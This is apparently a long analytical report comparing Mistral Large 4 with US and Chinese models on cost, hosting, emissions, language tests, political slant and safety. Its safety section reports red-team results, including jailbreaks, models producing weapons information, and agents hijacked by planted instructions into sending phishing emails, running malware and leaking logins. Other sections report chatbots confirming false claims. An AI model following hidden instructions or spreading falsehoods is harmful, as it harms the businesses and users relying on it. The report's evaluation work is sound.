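Dividing cost by attempts can make a weak model look cheap. Medium 3.5 costs half as much per attempted task as Large 4, but it does very badly on the tests and spends about five minutes on a task where Large 4 spends fifteen. Its list price is higher than Large 4's, at $1.50 and $7.50. Mistral now recommends Large 4 for new projects.

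When the preview of Large 4 came out, LeMagIT wrote in *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) that its biggest flaw was the cost of running it. Measurements support that criticism, since the preview cost $4.21 per task, only a little less than GLM-5.3, and scored lower. The finished model costs 51% less than the preview and takes 15 minutes per task instead of 25.

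Mistral says the bill fell because extra training made the model reason more efficiently, and reports 30% fewer output tokens on Terminal-Bench. That reduction alone cannot halve a bill, so the model must also have processed fewer input tokens or the customer must have paid less for them, for example through caching. Customers can save more by choosing medium reasoning, which costs about a third less than high but scores three points lower.

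GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is the strongest argument against Large 4 on price. Artificial Analysis found that it scored two points higher than Large 4 at little more than a quarter of the cost. Mistral's own chart puts Flash at 14.2% on FrontierCode, well below Large 4, but the difference in success rate is much smaller than the difference in cost. Flash is the better choice for a customer who cares only about price and general ability.

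The comparison with US closed models is less clear because their most recent public costs come from older versions of the index. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured costs per task of $2.03 for Claude Opus 5, $2.75 for Claude Fable 5 and $1.53 for Sonnet 5. In August, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.86 per task, against $0.86 for the Chinese Kimi K3 and $0.03 for DeepSeek's V4-Flash, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek's V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run*. These figures cannot be compared with Large 4's $2.06, which was measured on version 5. Within each version, though, the leading US models usually cost several times as much as the cheapest Chinese ones.

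SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells analysis of AI costs, argues that a model's real price is its cost per task, because a stronger model may solve the same problem with fewer tokens. Some stronger models do, but others use more. When Anthropic cut the price of its Opus line to $5 and $25 in November 2025, the new Opus 4.5 used 60% more tokens than its predecessor on the same tests, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). The cost of running the tests fell from about $3,100 to $1,500, less than the price cut suggested.

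### What self-hosting takes

Self-hosting replaces the charge per token with the cost of hardware and staff. The hardware must first have enough GPU memory to hold the model's weights. A mixture-of-experts model needs all its weights in memory because a router in each main layer picks a few small networks, called experts, for each token and may pick different ones for the next.

Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion weights and routes each token through 4 of 128 experts plus a shared one, according to Maier. The weights take up about 1,050 gigabytes at 8 bits (one byte) each, or 525 at 4 bits. The most common Nvidia data-centre GPUs hold 80 gigabytes (H100), 141 (H200) or 192 (B200), according to Spheron, a company that rents them out. Dividing a model's size by a GPU's memory gives the smallest number of those GPUs that can hold it.

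| Model | Weights (billions) | Memory at 8 bits | H100s at 8 bits | H200s at 8 bits | H100s at 4 bits | H200s at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 1,050 | 1,050 GB | 14 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 | 753 GB | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 | 675 GB | 9 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 128 | 128 GB | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 | 119 GB | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

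A working system needs more than this, because the GPUs must also store intermediate results for every conversation in progress, and these grow with the length of the text. Servers usually contain eight GPUs. With Large 4 loaded at 8 bits, eight H200s have only 78 gigabytes left, too little to serve many users with long documents, while eight B200s would have almost 500. vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, a guide from the makers of a popular program for running models, specifies eight H200s for Large 3 at 8 bits, three more than the minimum.

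Storing the weights at 4 bits instead of 8 halves the memory they need but can reduce quality. vLLM found that the 4-bit version of Large 3 performed worse on texts longer than about 64,000 tokens and slightly worse on images, and it recommends 8 bits for long texts. Large 4 accepts up to a million tokens at once, so a company that wants to use such long inputs should plan for 8 bits.

The smaller models need much less hardware. Heise online's report that Medium 3.5 can run on four GPUs is plausible, since four H100s have 320 gigabytes of memory, enough for its weights even at 16 bits. Mistral lists a minimum of four H100 units or two H200 units for Small 4. If these are single GPUs, either option has more than twice the memory that the weights need at 8 bits.

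Medium 3.5 and Small 4 need similar amounts of memory, but Medium 3.5 needs far more computation. It uses all 128 billion of its weights for each token, according to Thunder Compute, another GPU rental company, while Small 4 uses about 6 billion. Small 4 can therefore serve far more requests on the same machine. Large 4 uses 49 billion weights per token, which helps explain how Mistral can charge less for it than for Medium 3.5, even though Medium 3.5 has only an eighth as many weights in total.

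Self-hosting saves money only if the machines are busy. As a rough calculation, if a B200 costs $3 an hour to rent, a server with eight costs about $17,500 a month. In the coding example above, the same money would buy about 24,000 attempts a month through Mistral's API at full price, or about 109,000 with caching. A company below that volume pays more by hosting the model itself, even before maintenance. One that uses the server only during office hours has to fit the whole volume into less than a quarter of the month to break even. Published advice on self-hosting comes largely from companies that rent out GPUs, including Spheron and Thunder Compute, which profit when customers self-host.

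The usual reason to self-host Large 4 is control over data and access. Small 4 and other small models are cheaper to host, but their API prices are also very low, so self-hosting can still take a large volume of use to break even.

### Emissions, water and materials

In July 2025 Mistral published a life-cycle study of Large 2, its flagship model at the time. A life-cycle study adds up a product's environmental effects, from making the equipment it needs to using the product. Mistral worked with Carbone 4, a French climate consultancy, and ADEME, the French environment agency, to estimate the model's greenhouse gas emissions, water consumption and depletion of metals and minerals. Such studies convert this depletion into an equivalent weight of antimony.

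Training and 18 months of use produced the equivalent of 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide, consumed 281,000 cubic metres of water and used up materials equivalent to 660 kilograms of antimony. A 400-token answer added 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide, 45 millilitres of water and 0.16 milligrams of antimony. The total emissions equal those of about 18 billion such answers. Mistral did not publish the electricity used per answer, so outsiders cannot recalculate the emissions for a different power supply.

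A month later, Google reported that the median text request to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water, and caused 0.03 grams of emissions, about a thirty-eighth of Mistral's figure. The two emissions figures are not directly comparable, because Google reported on a typical request of unstated length and took credit for the clean electricity it buys. Its water figure counts the water that its data centres consume. At the average carbon intensity of US electricity, the electricity alone for the same request would cause about 0.09 grams of emissions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a figure of 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT request in June 2025 but did not explain the method.

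DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model gave no emissions figure, but it did give the length of the final training run, 2.8 million GPU-hours. At 700 watts per chip, that is nearly 2 gigawatt-hours, excluding cooling and other equipment. The emissions depend mostly on where the electricity comes from. The energy think tank Ember put the 2024 average at roughly 560 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in China, 380 in the US and 45 in France. The same training run would have emitted about 1,100 tonnes in China, 740 in the US and 90 in France.

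This advantage depends on where the servers are, so a French host that runs GLM-5.3 benefits from French electricity just as Mistral does. A European location doesn't guarantee it, because some European countries still burn a lot of coal. Mistral served the preview of Large 4 from its own European data centres but also planned to offer the model from other regions. A buyer who cares about emissions has to ask which data centre will handle the requests.

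The 2025 figures are also a poor guide to newer models. Large 4 uses fewer weights per token than Large 2 did, but an agent may write tens of thousands of tokens for one task and read millions. Energy use can also differ between types of task, which is why PEReN, a French government unit that specialises in digital regulation, compared several kinds of text generation in its study. PEReN measured only the electricity used to generate text, not the effects of training, water use or chip manufacture.

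## Tests of language, news accuracy and political content

US and Chinese models have the highest scores on most published tests of European languages, although a small model with extra training in one language can handle its grammar better than much larger models. On news, Mistral's chatbot repeats false claims about as often as the average chatbot, and more often than Claude. The clearest political difference is that Chinese models are more likely than US models to repeat the Chinese government's positions. Running them on a European server does not remove what they learned in training.

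### Scores in European languages

Mistral says Large 4's training text covers more than 160 languages, including every official EU language. It made a similar claim for Large 3, saying the model would be useful to "billions who speak different native languages" (Davies, 2025, *Mistral, Europe's AI champion, releases new, smaller frontier models*). A buyer cannot tell from either claim how much text there was in each language or how well the model learned it.

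Polish has about 40 million speakers, and Large 3, Mistral's flagship when it came out, had a modest result on a test of Polish language and culture. It scored 70.7% and ranked 60th of 165 models, according to Codesota's *Mistral-Large-2512*. It scored 75% on culture and tradition, 67% on grammar and 64% on vocabulary.

Two other tests cover all 24 official EU languages. MMMLU is a translation of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in English covering 57 subjects, and MMLU-ProX is a translation of a harder version. The table gives average scores from February 2026. They come from *Multitask Language Understanding on MMMLU (24 official EU languages)* and the MMLU-ProX page on Wizwand, a website that compiles benchmark results. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

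| Model | Origin | MMMLU | MMLU-ProX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 30B | China | 80.6 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | US | 79.9 | 68.0 |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | France | 76.0 | 65.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | US | 75.8 | 61.6 |
| Qwen 3 14B | China | 75.8 | 67.5 |
| EuroLLM 22B | European research consortium | 65.6 | 46.8 |

Mistral's model did about as well as Google's slightly larger Gemma on the first test and better on the second. Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B matched or beat Mistral's model with little more than half as many weights. EuroLLM scored well below all three despite its focus on European languages, and Apertus 70B ranked lower still on MMMLU. These results are hard to reconcile with the University of Edinburgh's description of EuroLLM-22B as equal or superior to global models of similar size on multilingual tasks. The developers' technical report, *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), also cites strong results in translation,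 which neither test measures.

All the models in the table can be downloaded, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has also tested closed models on MMMLU. In late 2025 it reported 87.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 83.8% for Claude Opus 4, compared with 83.2% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 82.2% for DeepSeek V3.1, both Chinese models. These scores are not comparable with those in the table because the standard edition of MMMLU covers 14 languages from around the world. They suggest that the best Chinese open-weight models were close to most US models in languages other than English.

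### What translated exams miss

Translating an English exam distorts the results, according to *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (Lillepalu and Alumäe, 2025). Translations contain errors, especially machine translations into languages with less text to learn from, so a model can lose points because a question is garbled. The questions also still reflect the interests of the people who wrote them. The paper cites Global-MMLU, a study that found that 28% of MMLU questions require culturally sensitive knowledge and that 84.9% of the questions about particular places concern North America or Europe.

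Scores on exams originally written in a language match its speakers' judgements of the models better than scores on translated exams do. For Chinese, the correlation with human judgements was 0.68 for a native exam and 0.47 to 0.49 for translated ones, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For Korean, it was 0.94 for native and 0.86 for translated exams.

Lillepalu and Alumäe built a native test for Estonian, which has about a million native speakers. It includes 1,614 questions from Estonian school exams and 800 from an Estonian board game. One board game question asks on which island the Nargen Opera usually performs. Another task gives the model 200 pairs of adjectives and nouns and asks for each pair in seven grammatical forms. Estonian has 14 noun cases, so a translated English exam cannot test this skill. The table shows results for some of the 26 chat models. The average covers six of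 the seven tasks because some models failed the seventh completely.

| Model | Origin | Average (of 100) | School exams | Noun forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | US, closed | 64 | 90% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | US, closed | 59 | 88% | 93% |
| Kimi K2 | China, open-weight | 53 | 88% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V3 | China, open-weight | 48 | 82% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with Estonian training | US weights, Estonian project | 45 | 58% | 81% |
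| EuroLLM 9B | European research consortium | 41 | 61% | 64% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | China, open-weight | 36 | 78% | 36% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | France | 27 | 57% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | US, open-weight | 24 | 54% | 10% |

EuroLLM did much better here than on the translated exams. With 9 billion weights, it beat the 80-billion-weight Qwen3-Next because it was far better at Estonian grammar, although it answered fewer exam questions correctly. Translated exams mostly test knowledge, which depends heavily on a model's size, so they probably underrate small models that specialise in languages.

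The only Mistral model in the test, the small Nemo, ranked near the bottom. EuroLLM scored higher with fewer weights, so a model from a European developer isn't necessarily good at Estonian. Training on Estonian text matters more. The EstLLM project trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B further on Estonian, which raised its score on noun forms from 10% to 81% and made it the best small model in the test. The resulting model also had a higher average score than a Qwen model with 235 billion weights.

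The European Commission took the same approach with its translation department's model, which it trained on Euramis, the EU institutions' database of professional translations. According to Slator, the Commission started from Mixtral partly because it wanted to use European technology, so the choice is weak evidence that Mixtral was the best base available. The description of the resulting model as "a better option for EU topics" comes from the department itself.

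Lillepalu and Alumäe also asked people to compare pairs of Estonian answers from unnamed models. The researchers translated and adapted most of the questions from an English set. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both scored about 0.75 and Mistral Nemo scored 0.33, on a scale where 1 means winning every comparison. Scores on the school exams agreed well with the human judgements (a correlation of 0.86), but scores on summarising news did not (0.44). A good summary can differ a lot from the reference text used in automatic scoring.

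The researchers also found that the same large open-weight model could give much better or worse answers depending on which company hosted it, and they excluded seven hosts for this reason. A buyer who rents an open-weight model should therefore test it on the host that will run it.

These models are now old, but newer ones have been ranked. The Institute of the Estonian Language's *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu* ranks models on six Estonian tests, and the non-profit EuroEval runs a leaderboard for European languages. The institute's overall score averages only the tests each model took, so a model that skipped a hard test can look better than it is. Comparing scores on individual tests avoids this problem.

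### Political views and the developer's country

A fluent model can still describe politics in a way that reflects where it came from. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers, Noels and colleagues (2024) asked a range of popular models to describe a large number of politically important people in the six official languages of the United Nations, then analysed the moral judgements in the descriptions. Calling an activist a brave reformer, for example, is a different judgement from calling the same person a troublemaker.

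The tests showed consistent differences between models from different parts of the world. US models also differed from each other on progressive values, and Chinese models divided into those made mainly for the domestic market and those made for users abroad. The same model also judged people differently depending on the language of the question, so a French company might get different pictures of a politician from the same model by asking in French and in English.

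The study, published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026, shows that models' judgements vary with their origin, but not that developers intended this. Training text, the people who rate answers and the company's instructions can all produce such differences. The study has no neutral standard for judging a politician, so it cannot rank the models by accuracy. A user who prefers a European developer's outlook has a reason to choose a European model, but that reason rests on taste or values.

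A US or European model can also absorb a foreign government's message, even if its developer has no ties to that government. A study in *Nature* found that models gave more positive answers about China's government when asked in Chinese than in English, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom, and suggested that state control of the press shapes the text models learn from.

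### Censorship in Chinese apps and weights

A Chinese developer can control its model's answers in two ways. It can add a filter to its own app that blocks questions or replaces answers, but the filter does not affect copies of the model run elsewhere. It can also train the model to refuse certain questions or give the government's version of events, and that training carries over to every downloaded copy. Asking the app and a self-hosted copy the same questions would show which kind of control is being used.

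In 2025, CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, compared DeepSeek's models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. On politically sensitive questions, the DeepSeek models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers as the US models, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China. Readers also cannot tell from the ratio alone how common such answers were.

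CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, is more informative. CAISI had a list of Chinese Communist Party talking points for each question and measured the average share that the model's answers agreed with. The share was about 26% for questions in Chinese, 7% in English, and very small in Spanish and Arabic. In Chinese, Kimi was about as censored as DeepSeek's R1-0528, which had been the most censored Chinese model in CAISI's tests. The scores are not comparable with those from CAISI's earlier DeepSeek evaluation, which used fewer questions.

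For someone who works in Spanish, the measured effect is therefore small. The talking points can still come up on subjects that matter to Europeans. Underreported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* cites an Estonian analysis in which DeepSeek was asked about the killings in the Ukrainian town of Bucha. The model acknowledged international concern in vague terms and added, unprompted, that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue". This kind of slant is harder for a reader to notice than a refusal.

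Researchers disagree about whether further training removes this behaviour. The US company CTGT trained another model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a method called distillation. It then gave both models 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one that did not mention China. AI models from four US companies judged the answers. The DeepSeek model refused sensitive questions or gave answers favourable to China, but the new model did not, according to *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026). Asked about camps for Uyghurs, the DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of them, while the new one described "internment-type facilities".

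By contrast, *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (MPF), found in tests that developers who built on Chinese models had trouble removing the official slant. Both results can be true. Distillation passes on only what appears in the training examples, and CTGT intended its model for financial reasoning. Developers who adapt a Chinese model's own weights start with everything it has learned. CTGT also tested only one pair of models and could not explain why the censorship did not carry over.

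MPF also warned that Europeans could use a chatbot built on a Chinese model without knowing it. Buying from a European supplier does not rule this out, since Mistral's own API offers Chinese models. Buyers can ask suppliers which model they use. Political slant matters little when extracting figures from invoices, but a school, a news service or an analyst of Chinese property companies has good reason to test for it.

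### Resistance to Russian propaganda

In 2026, the Institute of the Estonian Language published a test of how AI models respond to Russian propaganda. It asked 60 models 75 questions about 14 of the Kremlin's claims, for example that Russia legitimately evacuated Ukrainian children from war zones. The questions were in English, Russian and Estonian, and their wording was neutral, biased or manipulative. The models could not search the web. Each answer got a score from 1, for repeating the Russian position, to 5, for a balanced answer.

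*New report raises concerns over Russian propaganda* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that all four Mistral models scored below 40% and that at least 12 of their answers referred to outlets under EU sanctions, such as RT and Sputnik. Mistral's best model ranked 47th, behind several Chinese models (Trabucchi, *European AI and the propaganda test*). Anthropic's models took the top places, led by Claude Fable 5 with 95.2 (The Decoder, *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*). Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus came next.

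The grader was Claude Opus 4.5, so Anthropic's lead could partly come from a bias towards answers like its own. Experts from Propastop, an Estonian group that tracks disinformation, checked the grading. Lillepalu and Alumäe's results are also somewhat reassuring. They used an earlier Claude model to judge Estonian answers, and its scores had a correlation of 0.94 with those of human judges. It ranked itself third, while the humans ranked it first. Both the model version and the task were different there, but favouritism would have to be very strong to explain Mistral's position near the bottom.

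Arvi Tavast, the institute's director, said that commercial models seemed more robust than open ones. Nemotron 3, whose weights are public, is an exception and ranked just behind the Claude models. Open models are therefore not necessarily easy to fool, although their developers often leave more of the safeguards to customers.

Mistral replied that the institute had tested raw models, before customers had adapted and checked them, and that its own Vibe Work product filters out questionable sources. This is fair for the finished product, but a ministry that downloads the weights because it cannot use a cloud service gets the raw model and has to add and test such filters itself.

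### False claims in the news

NewsGuard, a US company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests whether chatbots repeat false claims. Its audits usually cover ten false claims circulating online, with three prompts for each. NewsGuard asks neutrally whether the claim is true, asks for details as if it were true, and asks the chatbot to write something that spreads it. The score is the share of these 30 answers that contain the false claim. NewsGuard also sells data that AI companies use to improve their chatbots, so it benefits when audits reveal a problem.

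In September 2025 NewsGuard published scores for named chatbots for the first time, from its August audit. NewsGuard's *One-Year AI Audit Progress Report* (2025) found that the ten chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time on average, up from 18% a year earlier. Euronews (2025) reported that Claude had the lowest rate, 10%, followed by Gemini with 17%, while ChatGPT reached 40% and Perplexity 47%. Le Chat, as Mistral's chatbot was then called, had a rate of 37%, or 11 of 30 answers. Its one-answer lead over ChatGPT is not meaningful in a sample this small, but the eight-answer gap between Le Chat and Claude is much harder to attribute to chance.

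Le Chat's rate was also 37% in 2024, according to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025). That was about twice the average at the time, so Le Chat became average only because the other chatbots got worse. NewsGuard links the general rise to a change in how chatbots handle uncertainty. They declined to answer about 31% of the prompts in 2024, but none by August 2025.

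In April 2026 NewsGuard tested only the free version of Le Chat, using ten false claims about the war in Iran spread by Russian, Chinese or Iranian state-aligned sources. *Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods* (Blachez, 2026) reported the results by type of prompt.

| Prompt | False answers in English | False answers in French |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
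| Question that assumes the claim is true | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Request to write something that spreads the claim | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Total | 15 of 30 | 17 of 30 |

The headline figures of 50% and 57% combine two problems, writing fake news on request and confirming false claims in answer to leading questions. The second is more worrying for ordinary users, because someone who asks for a fake story already knows it is false. When asked about a typhus outbreak on the French aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle that never happened, Le Chat confirmed it and cited a site from the Pravda network. This network consists of hundreds of sites that publish pro-Russian material, apparently in part to get it into chatbots' answers.

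The audit tested only Le Chat, so it cannot show that Le Chat is worse than its rivals. The nearest comparison is NPR's test with NewsGuard in July 2026, which used 30 neutral and leading questions based on 15 false claims from Russia, China and Iran. Six US chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) correctly debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. On the same two types of question, Le Chat gave 13 acceptable English answers out of 20 in April, or 65%.

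Ten percentage points are only two answers out of 20, and the tests used different claims. NPR also marked more strictly, counting a muddled answer as a failure. Together, the tests suggest that the US chatbots were somewhat better on average, though by less than the headline figure of 50% implies. Google objected that NPR's questions were rare and did not represent normal use, a criticism that applies equally to the audits of Le Chat. NPR also found that ordinary search results failed to challenge false claims more often than the chatbots did.

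Asking questions in French does not reliably produce better answers. In July 2025 NewsGuard tested Le Chat on false claims about France and President Emmanuel Macron, and the chatbot repeated them 40% of the time in French and 58% in English. By April 2026 its French answers were slightly worse. NewsGuard also tested ten leading chatbots in seven languages, counting refusals as failures. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary, they failed 34% of the time in French, 39% in Italian, 43% in both German and English, and 48% in Spanish. The supply of good sources may partly explain such differences. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools make more mistakes on subjects where unreliable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

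Web search matters for the same reason. The French armed forces use a customised Mistral chatbot with no internet access, so it cannot pick up new false stories from the Pravda network while answering, though it keeps any it absorbed during training. The Estonian test, which also gave the models no web access, is closer to how this chatbot works than NewsGuard's audit of the consumer app.

Newer audits include both Mistral and DeepSeek. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) tested 11 chatbots and found an average false-claim rate of more than 28%. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) repeated the test with the same 11, and readers can get the results by filling in a form on its page.

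### Advice on how to vote

On 21 October 2025, eight days before the Dutch parliamentary election, the country's data protection authority warned voters not to rely on chatbots for voting advice. It had tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's chatbot with 1,500 fictitious voter profiles, asking for the three parties that best matched each profile's policy preferences, according to Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025).

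The chatbots put either the hard-right Party for Freedom (PVV) or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases. For one chatbot the share was above 80%, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' announcement *AP warns* (2025). The PVV came first in 30% of cases and GroenLinks-PvdA in 25%, as reported in Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). The chatbots steered voters with right-wing views towards the PVV and voters with left-wing views towards GroenLinks-PvdA, while parties nearer the centre appeared less often.

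These shares would be reasonable if most of the profiles matched those two parties, so the authority compared the chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two Dutch voting websites. These sites ask users for their views on a fixed list of issues and calculate how well those views match each party's stated positions. A chatbot normally produces a likely answer from its training text or a web search instead. This probably favours the best-known party on each side.

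The authority's warning applied to all four chatbots, so it gave Dutch voters no reason to trust Mistral's advice more than that of the US products. Most older voters would not ask a chatbot for such advice. The Dutch research programme AlgoSoc reported that 5.9% of people aged 55 and over were likely to use AI for political advice and another 9.9% might, compared with 8.4% and 15.9% of people aged 35 to 54.

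## Safety and security tests

In Mistral's own test, Large 4 refused malicious hacking requests more often than the other open-weight models in the comparison. In 2025 an outside tester found earlier Mistral models far easier to misuse than US ones. Large 4 is among the stronger open-weight models at finding and repairing security flaws. It beats the leading US models on one prominent test, but mainly because they refuse to take it. Anyone who downloads the weights has to provide most of the protection a hosted service would include.

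Safety tests cover two kinds of risk. The first is misuse, where a user asks the model for help with something harmful, such as fraud. The second is hijacking, where the user is honest but the model follows instructions that a third party has hidden in an email or web page. A firm whose staff use a model to summarise contracts faces little risk from misuse, but hijacking becomes a serious concern if the model can also read incoming email and send replies. A company that offers a chatbot to the public has to worry about misuse too.

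### Refusal rates

Testers measure misuse by sending a model a fixed list of harmful requests. A grader, usually another AI model, decides whether each answer helps or declines, and the refusal rate is the share declined. Because a model that refuses everything scores 100%, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that also includes harmless requests on the same subjects. The index combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless ones answered, and gives refusals more weight.

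The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out subjects such as bias, where people disagree about the right answer. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, including any filters. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without filters, because a determined attacker would do the same. The open-weight results are a fair guide to a downloaded copy, but they probably understate the safety of a well-filtered service built on the same weights.

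Mistral published refusal rates for malicious cyber requests on 29 October 2026, when it released the weights of Large 4.

| Model | Developer's country | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 97% |
| Mistral Large 4 preview | France | 95% |
| Kimi K3 | China | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | US | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | China | 51% |

Mistral ran this test itself and averaged the results on the cyber-related prompts from three public collections. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests in ten categories, only one of which covers malware and hacking. StrongREJECT has 313 harmful questions on many subjects. AgentHarm gives the model harmful tasks to carry out with software tools. These collections contain fairly few cyber prompts. With 50 prompts, for instance, the three-point gap between Large 4 and Kimi K3 would be one or two answers. The gap between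 Large 4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is far too large to be explained by the small number of prompts.

The comparison includes only open-weight models, so it does not show how Large 4 compares with Claude or GPT. It also leaves out DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the two Chinese models that beat Large 4 in the cyber defence chart in the same post. Developers can train on public prompts. These prompts are also usually openly malicious, whereas a careful criminal would pretend to be a security professional.

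A single refusal rate is also a poor measure of what a persistent user can get. On 3 December 2026 Arena, the company behind the LMArena votes, published a test of 15 open-weight models. It used 735 requests that the models should have refused, taken from real conversations and involving hacking, fraud or invasion of privacy. Each model tried every request five times in a test environment with no internet connection. According to *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the models complied in about 15% of runs on average. The rate was 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, from the US company Thinking Machines. Two Chinese models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and MiniMax M3.1 Flash, complied in 8.4% and 44.2% of runs. The article gives no figure for a Mistral model.

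Over five runs, the average share of requests that succeeded at least once rose to 28.8%, and MiniMax's share rose to 68.3%. If every request had the same independent chance of success on each run, MiniMax's share would have reached about 95%. The model therefore refuses some requests consistently and complies with others on some runs. By the same reasoning, if Large 4 complies with 3.4% of malicious cyber requests on one try, it would comply with between 3.4% and 16% of them at least once in five tries.

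Arena also found that in 29.5% of cases a model used a tool on the task before refusing it. A grader who reads only the final answer would count these as clean refusals. Refusal rates from chat tests are therefore a poor guide for companies that let a model act on their systems.

### Red-team reports on Mistral and its rivals

In red-teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave. The best-known red-teaming report on Mistral, published by Enkrypt AI (2025) in May 2025, covers two models that read both images and text, Pixtral Large and Pixtral 12B. It reported that 68% of its harmful prompts succeeded. The models were 60 times more likely than OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce content that sexually exploits children, and 18 to 40 times more likely to give dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some of the weapons answers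 were highly detailed.

A ratio of 60 means that the US models failed less than 2% of these tests, since no model can fail more than 100%, but it does not show how often either side failed. For example, if the US models failed 0.5% of the tests, the Pixtral models failed 30%. Enkrypt AI also benefits from alarming results, because it sells the kinds of filters and monitoring that the report recommends. However, its choice of prompts would have to be extremely biased to produce a gap this wide between models that faced the same tests.

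Another test from the same period gave a much better result. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, rated a Mistral text model from November 2024 "Very Good", the second-best of five grades, on its French-language safety test. The entry, *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)*, covers the model combined with a filter that checks its answers. Enkrypt AI attacked models that accept images, so the two results do not contradict each other. Together they suggest that a filter and the type of attack can matter as much as the model's maker.

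Mistral has since replaced all three models, and Large 4 reads images itself. The 2025 findings are a reason to test Large 4's image features before offering them to the public, but they are not evidence that it has the same faults. Its 97% refusal rate covers only cyber requests, so it does not show that Large 4 is free of those faults.

The main government evidence on Chinese models comes from CAISI. In its September 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times more likely than agents built on US models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

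The hijacking results should worry a business more than a low refusal rate, because hijacking harms the company that uses the model. The gaps are large even allowing for CAISI's possible bias, though DeepSeek has replaced R1-0528 several times since that evaluation. Mistral's figure of 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro suggests that DeepSeek was still releasing models with weak refusals in 2026, but the figures for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 show that this is not true of every Chinese developer. CAISI did not test a Mistral model, so buyers cannot use its evaluation to compare Mistral with US or Chinese models.

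US models also vary in how well their safeguards resist attack. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI measured what an attacker would have to spend to make four closed US models help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300 (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

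The security company Gray Swan tests newer models. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, single attempts to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. In Gray Swan's public competition that month, attacks on 24 models succeeded least often against an OpenAI model (0.3% of attempts) and most often against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%). *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst in a new tracker of how AI agents behave. Some closed models were also cheap to break in FAR.AI's test, so buyers should check the results for each model rather than rely on its country or licence.

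### Cyber tests and the effect of refusals

Large 4's most striking result is in cyber defence. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched its Cyber Index on 25 September to measure how well models find and fix security flaws when they can read the software's source code. It combines three tests:

- CWE-Bench-AA has 120 tasks in which the model audits open-source software for a flaw and repairs it without breaking anything else.
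- DeepsecBench-AA checks whether the model finds flaws that human experts have confirmed.
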